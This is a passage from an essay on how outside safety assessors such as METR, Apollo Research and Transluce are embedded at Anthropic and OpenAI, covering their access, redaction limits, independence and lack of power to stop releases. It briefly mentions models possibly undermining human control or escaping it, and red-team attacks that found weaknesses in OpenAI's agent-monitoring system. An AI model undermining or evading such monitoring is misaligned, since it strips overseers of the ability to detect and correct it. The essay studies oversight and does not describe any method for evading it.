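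This was a clear improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review that METR had agreed to before the announcement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact any part of their review or stop them from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

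METR had already given Anthropic an unwelcome finding under the older arrangements. Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this, which is a finding of "not shown" in the terms used for internal verifiers. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original. This is good practice because a company's corrections then can't erase the finding that prompted them.

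In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Any Anthropic employee who had suspected the same could now cite a published outside opinion.

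METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

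### Four organisations inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors. One of these was that the company should have time to fix what they found before they published it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations:

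- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
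- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire differs from the other three organisations because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and considers all four good choices, but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

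Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms and does not claim employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can see selected tests, many transcripts, safety documentation and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what it didn't get.

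OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff for the pilot, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since the Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models.

Apollo has a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the work as essential to the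 agreement.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if the report describes a flaw in a monitoring system that the company has not yet fixed. It is less reasonable if the report concerns a model about to launch, because customers and regulators would get the warning after the release. Setting a maximum delay, and telling the board on the first day, would leave time for repairs without letting the company hold the report until a convenient moment.

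### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, requires outside review of some Risk Reports. The reviewers should know AI safety research well, have incentives to be open and honest about Anthropic's systems, and have no major conflicts of interest. They should see the report with few or no redactions and publish their review. In its October update, Anthropic added that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

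These rules are sensible, but Anthropic still picks the reviewers. In Gujarat, the researchers took this choice away from the factories and assigned auditors at random. AI developers would find that difficult, since only a few organisations can do the work. An independent board committee could instead choose reviewers from a list that the company's executives did not write.

METR is in a stronger financial position than the Gujarat auditors were. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need any one company's business to survive. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies, and it could not write these reports unless they let it in.

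Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with a flat no. His main objections are that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's November reviews count against the idea that it can only agree with the company hosting it, but his objection about revocation still holds.

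A company can influence an assessor without dismissing it, because an assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, even if it is not paid. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a few months, and Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not settled. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed access, assessors would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

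### Publishing is not stopping

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable power to stop a release. They can inspect, object and publish within the agreed limits.

Transluce comes closest to this arrangement, though indirectly. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release but otherwise depends on briefings from the company's leaders, so an outside report gives it something to compare with those briefings. However, a six-week review of selected tests won't cover every launch, and the committee may read it after the model has been released.

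Assessors may also find it difficult to say a clear "no". Boeing's verifiers compared aircraft with detailed regulations, but an assessor with no agreed requirement can only offer another opinion, however well informed, even with full access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready.

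### A witness and a second finding

Suppose an assessor is reading transcripts when the evaluator in the invented example reports four unauthorised logins. The team lead now has to consider that someone outside the company may find the same four transcripts, which makes it riskier to record the logins as a fault in the test. If the assessor independently reaches the same conclusion, managers will also find it harder to blame the evaluator's attitude or competence.

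In the earlier rough calculation, the verifier had a 10 per cent chance of someone later tracing a hidden defect back to them, and gained by staying silent. If the other figures stay the same, reporting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 32 per cent. An outside assessor who reads a large share of the transcripts might well raise it that far, but one who sees only a selection chosen by the company might not.

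Embedded assessors are most useful to staff who can talk to them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

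A company has legitimate reasons to control who discusses its secrets. But an evaluator whose finding has just disappeared especially needs to talk privately, and under this rule OpenAI would learn of the conversation beforehand. A worker at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can go directly to the resident inspector's office.

Employees may also feel that working closely with an outside assessor is dangerous. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety in autumn 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. That does not establish why OpenAI fired any of the three, but the next person OpenAI asks to help an assessor will probably think about his firing.

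### Whether the company thins out its own team

An outside assessor could also leave inside staff worse off. Executives who can point to METR or Apollo may find it easier to cut the company's own evaluators, especially when the assessors work for nothing. The following figures are invented, but they show how the trade could go wrong. A company's own team catches 80 per cent of serious defects, and an assessor catches 30 per cent of those the team misses:

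| The company's own team catches | Defects missed without an assessor | Defects missed with an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 71 per cent | 29 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 40 per cent | 28 per cent |

If the company keeps its team, the assessor cuts the number of missed defects by almost a third. If it shrinks the team until it catches only 60 per cent, more defects get through than before the assessor arrived. The calculation assumes the assessor is as likely to catch a defect the team missed as one it found. An assessor who relies on the company's tests and transcripts will probably miss some of the same defects, so the benefit may be smaller.

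Outsiders sometimes find what insiders have missed. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. But someone at OpenAI still has to fix those weaknesses, repeat the tests on the next version and do the same for every model that outsiders don't have time to examine.

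Assessors also need the company's own verifiers, who can explain what a test was for, find the right transcripts and point out what is missing from them. If the company has cut those people, an assessor may have excellent access but nobody to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI could make such cuts visible by publishing how many evaluators they employ and how much computing power those evaluators get, and by letting the assessors comment on whether both are enough.
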